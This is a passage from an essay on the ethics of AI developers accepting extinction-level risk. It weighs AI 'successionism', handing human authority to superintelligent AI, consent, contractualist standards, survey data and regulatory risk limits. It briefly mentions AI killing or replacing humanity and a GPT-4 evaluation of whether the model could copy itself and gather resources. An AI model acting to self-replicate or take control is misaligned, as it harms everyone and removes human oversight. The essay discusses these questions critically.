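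If he is right, an AI killing everyone is strong evidence that it is not a worthy successor. Suppose half of the superintelligences we might build would be worthy, and that worthy ones would kill everyone 5 percent of the time, perhaps by accident, and unworthy ones 45 percent of the time. The overall risk of extinction is then 25 percent, but only a tenth of those extinctions would leave a worthy successor. So even if the builder values such a successor at 0.95, the break-even risk is just 10 percent, compared with 9 percent for someone who sees no value in successors.

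Shiller warns that attachment to our own species resembles bias towards one's own sex or race. Alexander answers that a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out their people was defending their right to live, not being racist. This is a convincing objection to any takeover by force, but it doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, in which nobody dies early. Alexander's own optimistic story allows for humans dying out peacefully while AIs settle the galaxy. Someone who objects even to a peaceful extinction has to rely on plain loyalty to humanity, like Musk's.

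### Why the idea appeals to builders

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he is mainly interested in why it spreads. Most people who work on making AI more powerful know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good people. They can relieve this discomfort by adopting a story in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit says that more common stories also relieve it, for instance that the good guys should build powerful AI first or that the risk is low. He regards successionism as a less common but unsurprising alternative.

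If a builder adopted successionism for this reason, the view would make the decision to build coherent but would not explain it, because the builder would have made the decision before adopting the view.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that anyone can tell such a story about a belief they dislike. For example, people might believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having an important secret insight. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or do anything, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes. Shiller is an exception, though his voluntary version is much milder than most. The commenter is right that being convenient doesn't make a belief false, but a builder whose career depends on the belief has good reason to check it carefully.

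Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had proved that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. A builder who accepts a 25 percent risk needs the bolder claim, but Shiller's paper supports only the modest one. Kulveit would rather leave the decision to people once they are much wiser, individually and together.

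### Would a successionist call it a catastrophe?

In 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. A successionist who expected AI to replace humanity with something better would count that replacement as part of the 75 percent chance that things go well. Musk's wording in March 2024, that AI "will end humanity", describes an event without judging it, so a successionist could use it sincerely and still think the event might be fine.

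Suppose first that the 10 to 25 percent risk is a risk of human extinction, whatever comes afterwards. If success is still worth 1.1, accepting a 25 percent risk breaks even when the world left after extinction is worth 0.7 on average. If a worthy successor is worth 0.95 and an unworthy one nothing, about 74 percent of extinctions would have to leave a worthy successor. That is a lot to expect, especially if AIs that kill everyone are mostly unworthy.

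Now suppose the 25 percent figure covers only outcomes that the successionist considers bad. If those outcomes are all worthless, the good ones have to be worth at least 1.33 on average. Imagine a 25 percent chance of extinction with a worthless successor, a 50 percent chance of extinction with a worthy one, and a 25 percent chance that people and AI flourish together, which is again worth 1.1. To break even, the builder must value a worthy successor at 1.45, or 45 percent more than human survival. This person could truthfully give a p(doom) of 25 percent while believing that humans have a 75 percent chance of dying out. An interviewer who suspects successionism should therefore ask about human extinction separately.

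In an intermediate case, the 25 percent includes some disappointing successors. A builder might regret a machine civilisation worth only 0.7 and count it as a failure, while losing much less than other people would. But "really, really badly" would be an odd way to describe a world that kept 70 percent of its value. Amodei's words are easier to understand if he thinks such a catastrophe would be terrible.

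### How common is the view?

Most claims about how common successionism is rest on personal impressions. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes that it does not seem common, although she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Shapiro, who used to hold the view, describes its supporters as a small but growing group. Torres wrote in 2025 that replacing humanity with autonomous AI had become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley.

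Torres's evidence included an interview in which Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, said he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. He said some of them consider it unethical to have a "bio baby". This is hearsay about unnamed people, so it doesn't show how many there are or whether they build anything important.

A remark by Faggella suggests that even supporters of accepting AI as humanity's successor consider the view rare. At a symposium he organised at the New York Academy of Sciences, the former congressman Brad Carson said that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that most of the audience disagreed with Carson, and that this was probably true of no other room in the country.

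The press has often made this view sound more widespread than it is. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Despite the headline, Landymore begins with the weaker claim that some of these figures are fairly relaxed about the prospect. Wright suggests that the dream of machine descendants helps explain why companies keep building AI despite the danger, but he also says that the most common reason builders give is the fear that an adversary will build it first.

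In November 2026 the debate turned to "handover", in which humans survive but let AI run the world. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to expect that people would safely cede authority to superintelligent AI, and to think that in many cases this would be right. Amodei had said on the record in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI, and also that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" a handover of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

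Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's earlier writing that he supports handover. He also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly dislikes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence.

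None of these remarks shows that anyone at Anthropic would accept human extinction. A person can want a benevolent AI to govern because they want people to live. Teslo spoke to someone at a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. That person said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying, which was his worst fear.

Handover to AI affects the break-even risk by changing what counts as success. Suppose the alternative is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A builder who values comfortable human lives under a benevolent AI at 1.4 should accept an extinction risk of up to 29 percent. Someone who cares more about self-government might value the same world at 0.9, and should refuse to build it even if the risk of extinction were zero.

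## Choosing a risk for oneself and imposing it on everyone

People who value self-government will also care about who decides to build the AI. Every break-even risk so far has come from one person's values, but a catastrophe would also harm eight billion other people. Building the AI can make sense by the builder's own values and still wrong the people who have to share the risk.

The builder would die with everyone else, which is some evidence of sincerity. But sharing the risk doesn't give the builder permission to impose it on others, any more than being in the car gives a drunk driver permission to endanger the passengers.

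Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI offers far more than five minutes, so the example is little help in judging how much risk is worth taking. But the driver at least asks the passenger, while Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives his company may be risking.

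### Roulette and surgery

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He was speaking to the news agency AFP at a summit in New Delhi (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Russell blamed governments more than executives. He believes that the head of every major AI company would like to stop, but that anyone who stopped alone would lose to competitors and be removed by investors.

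The odds in his comparison are about right, since a revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills 17 percent of the time, near the middle of Amodei's range. But people who play Russian roulette normally point the gun only at themselves, so the comparison understates the objection to what the builders are doing. It is also unfair to the builders, because success with AI might cure diseases and end poverty, while someone who survives a round of roulette is no better off than before.

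Bostrom rejects the comparison for that reason. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months without bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom argues that refusing the operation is dangerous too, because everyone now alive will die within a few decades if nobody finds a way to stop ageing.

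That is true, and the roulette comparison leaves it out. But the average person has about 40 years left, not several months, so they would lose much more if the operation killed them. Humanity as a whole isn't dying either, because new generations replace the people who die, and extinction would end that. And no surgeon would operate on eight billion people at once, including healthy two-year-olds, just because some of them were dying.

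### Why surgeons ask first

In 1914 a New York court heard the case of Mary Schloendorff, who had agreed to an examination under ether and said that surgeons had removed a tumour against her wishes. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". This right doesn't depend on whether the operation is a good idea.

This is partly because patients know things their surgeons don't, such as how much they want to be alive for a grandchild's birth in the spring. Surgeons may also have their own reasons to operate, just as an AI builder may want profit or a place in history. And if a patient chooses wrongly, the life at risk is their own.

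Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, because they can neither ask nor wait. This exception doesn't cover imposing a risk of AI catastrophe, since most adults can say whether they accept it. But more than two billion people are children, and someone would have to decide for them.

Häggström accepts that the medical rule doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop almost any large project. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything weaker than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the risk. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

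A majority vote to accept the risk would still impose it on billions of people who voted against it. Most laws also bind people who opposed them, but very few expose those people to a one-in-four chance of death. So even a builder who won the vote would need to explain when it is fair to impose a risk on people who have refused it.

### Three standards for imposing a risk

Under a standard of total expected benefit, a risk is acceptable if the expected gains to everyone add up to more than the expected losses. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and successful AI would give everyone 15 more. If launching the AI carried a 25 percent risk of killing everyone, people could expect 0.75 × 55, or 41.25, years after the launch. That is slightly more than 40, so the launch is acceptable under this standard, despite two billion expected deaths.

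**Each person's own expected benefit.** Under this standard, the risk is acceptable only if every person who bears it can expect to gain. If AI has a 25 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 15 years to each life, someone with 20 years left would expect 0.75 × 35, or 26.25, years and would gain. Someone with 60 years left would expect 0.75 × 75, or 56.25, years and would lose. Everyone with more than 45 years left would lose. This group is roughly everyone under thirty, or close to half of humanity.

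Contented people can lose in the same way. If AI improved life without lengthening it, someone whose life would become twice as good should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, while someone whose life would improve by only a tenth should accept no more than 9 percent.

The philosopher Johann Frick's 2015 paper "Contractualism and Social Risk" illustrates the appeal of this standard. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, and otherwise fail. If the doctors choose the second, about a thousand children will probably die. Yet they can defend the choice to every parent, because it gave that parent's child the better prospect. A builder offering 15 more years at a 25 percent risk could not defend the offer this way to a 20-year-old.

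The builder can give one if success would bring a life of 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, and the alternative is never building AI. Even a 20-year-old would gain enormously. The conflict between young and old returns if waiting is possible. Suppose again that waiting ten years would lower the risk from 25 percent to 10 percent.

| Person | Expected years if the launch is now | Expected years if it is in ten years |
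|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 1,050 | About 1,260 |
| Average person | 1,050 | About 990 |
| 80-year-old with a 60 percent chance of dying within the decade | 1,050 | About 510 |

Both dates are a good bet for all three people compared with never building AI. For the 20-year-old, launching now is a worse bet than waiting, but for the 80-year-old it is a far better one. The standard therefore doesn't determine which date to choose unless we add a view about which date people are entitled to expect.

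T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the main statement of contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. We judge whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing one person's objection with the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives, so small benefits to many people don't add up. In Scanlon's example, fallen equipment is giving a technician at a television station painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching.

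In the example with 15 more years, a 20-year-old killed by AI loses 60 years, while the people with the strongest objection to holding back miss out on 15 years. The 20-year-old can therefore reject the launch.

Contractualists disagree, however, about whether to discount an objection when the harm is unlikely. Frick thinks we should judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. On that view, the 20-year-old can object to a net loss of 3.75 expected years from the launch, while a person with 20 years left can object to losing 6.25 if it is held back. The older person has the stronger objection, so the launch might be permissible. Similarly, the 80-year-old in the table loses more by waiting than the 20-year-old loses by going ahead.

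So contractualism doesn't automatically side with caution, and a comparison of years alone may favour the old. But Scanlon's contractualism also counts reasons other than the size of a loss, such as who caused it. The builder would cause the 20-year-old's death, but not the illness that would kill the 80-year-old. An ambulance may break the speed limit to reach a dying patient, which puts pedestrians in slightly more danger, but no ambulance service would let its drivers take a one-in-four chance of killing a pedestrian.

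How careful the builder is also matters. In Scanlon's book, a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how careful people have to be. A builder who could cut the risk from 25 percent to 10 percent by waiting, and doesn't, has not been very careful. The 80-year-old will answer that they would die during the delay, which is a serious objection to waiting ten years but a much weaker one to waiting six months.

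Any principle that lets one company take a 25 percent risk must also let its rivals take it, and four independent gambles of that size would leave humanity a 32 percent chance of survival. Häggström similarly warns that if companies applied Aaronson's 2 percent limit separately to each new model, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than survival. Even the 80-year-old has a reason to reject a principle that lets risks accumulate in this way.

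In a 2003 paper, Hansson argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because motorists endanger one another and in return can all get around. With advanced AI, a handful of companies can endanger everybody, while hardly anybody can expose them to a similar risk. Other people would have to get a share of the benefits in return, which nobody has guaranteed them.

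### Who gains from haste

Bostrom thinks fairness is a reason to hurry, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a principle called prioritarianism. Adding that weight to Bostrom's calculations makes the best launch date earlier.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years ahead of them, on average, than people in rich ones, because their youth doesn't make up for their shorter lives. This is his reply to the objection that poor countries have younger populations, whose members should have more years left and so more reason to wait.

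Bostrom doubts that the young are worse off than the old just because they have had less life so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at thirty, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because the 20-year-old has lived longer. He suggests comparing total lifespans instead. By that measure, the worst-off people in rich countries are those now aged about eighty, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.

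Bostrom ranks people by how well they would do without AI. If we rank them by how their lives actually turn out, the same concern for the worst off can favour caution. About 650 million children are under five. Extinction would kill all of them before their fifth birthday, and by Bostrom's own measure of total lifespan they would be among the worst-off people who ever lived. Slightly fewer than five million children under five die each year now, so extinction would cause more than a century's worth of such deaths. A 25 percent chance of extinction is equivalent, in expectation, to over thirty years' worth.

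The people on whose behalf a builder might hurry also haven't said that they want this. Bostrom mentions that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interest, for example because they misunderstand their interests or care about their grandchildren, but that is no reason not to ask them. A surgeon who thinks a patient is wrong to refuse an operation still can't operate. Häggström says he isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to accepting a 95 percent chance of killing everyone in order to give people longer lives.

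Delay needs a justification too. Bostrom worries that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and that each new group of them may find it prudent to wait a little longer. The dying would then bear the consequences of a decision that healthier people made. A government planning a long pause therefore has as much reason to consult them as a company planning a launch has.

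### What people say they would accept

In the most relevant survey, of 933 Australians in 2025, about half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). If all years count equally, an average person with 40 years left should accept up to a 33 percent risk of death for the extra 20 years alone. Many respondents may also have taken "catastrophe" to mean something less than extinction, which would make their refusal even stricter.

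Some respondents may have doubted that AI could deliver the promised benefits, and others may have refused to trade lives for benefits, however large. Their answers therefore don't reliably measure how much they value extra years of life. They are better evidence of what people would agree to, since people can refuse a risk without justifying their refusal with a calculation, just as a patient can refuse surgery.

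In the same survey, 80 percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. A majority supported even a fifty-year delay, by which time most of the adults surveyed would be dead. Their support is hard to explain unless they care about what happens after they die, so a builder who gives future generations little weight probably disagrees with them.

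Noetel also reports that 94 percent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Few people know that number, and someone can want AI to be "as safe as flying" without demanding odds that low. The question about 20 extra years is more useful because it specifies both a risk and a reward.

American opinion seems similarly cautious. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its result doesn't show how much risk people would accept for a large benefit.

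Australians and Americans are also among the richest people in the world, so on Bostrom's account they have more to lose than most and less reason to hurry. The surveys can't rule out that a farmer in Malawi or a patient with terminal cancer would accept a much higher risk.

### Limits in other fields

Physicists faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago part of the American bomb project, wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had checked the physics, later denied that there was ever such a probability. This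 second-hand number is therefore better evidence of what Compton would have tolerated than of the danger itself.

Compton's limit of three in a million is less than a thirty-thousandth of a 10 percent risk. It was strict even by the standards of the time. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, it amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, while the war was killing more than 25,000 people a day. If Compton had counted only people then alive, ending the war one day sooner would have justified a risk of about eleven in a million. He and his colleagues also feared that Germany would build the bomb first, yet by Buck's account he would still have stopped if the risk had exceeded his limit.

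The physicists were less certain than Compton's limit suggests. Häggström notes that in their report on the question, they found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, a year after the first test. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources but that this needed more research, and it released the model anyway.

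Regulators limit the risks that other hazards can impose on the public. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, drawing on earlier work on nuclear power stations, treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should normally bear from a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Over forty years, that limit amounts to a 0.4 percent chance of death. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 280 times the limit each year. American regulators aim for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, even though such an accident may kill no one, as at Three Mile Island in 1979.

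An AI developer can fairly reply that AI promises a much larger benefit than a power station does, and that this justifies a much larger risk. But British companies must reduce even risks that are already below the limit, unless the burden of doing so would far outweigh the safety gained. An AI company that accepted this rule would have to show that further delay or more spending on safety was not worthwhile, however large the benefits of AI.

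### Acting for everyone

An AI developer who admits to gambling for personal reasons needs only their own values to make the choice coherent. A developer who claims to act for everyone is more like a pension fund manager. A manager who enjoys risk may bet their own savings on a single company, but has to invest the pensioners' money according to how much risk the pensioners can bear.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on whether builders use their own γ or the public's. In Jones's model, a builder with a γ of 1.11 can accept a 25 percent risk in exchange for rapid growth, but a builder deciding on behalf of a public with a γ of 2 can accept only about 5 percent.

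The builder's place in history doesn't count when the risk is imposed on everyone, because nobody else receives it. Contentment with AI successors or indifference to later generations could count only if the builder persuaded other people to share it. The Australian answers about delay suggest that it would be difficult to persuade people to be indifferent to later generations, and even Faggella thinks most audiences would disagree with him about AI successors.

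If builders say they are doing what is good for people, whether or not people agree, they are using their own view of a good life to decide how much danger other people should face. This is true even if they are sincere and right about what AI will bring.

In the Australian survey, the median respondent would accept at most about a 1 percent risk in exchange for 20 extra years and a stable climate. That is a tenth of the lowest figure in Amodei's range. Someone acting on these people's behalf would have to keep to that limit. A builder who expects AI to offer far more can describe those larger benefits, state the 25 percent risk, and ask them again.
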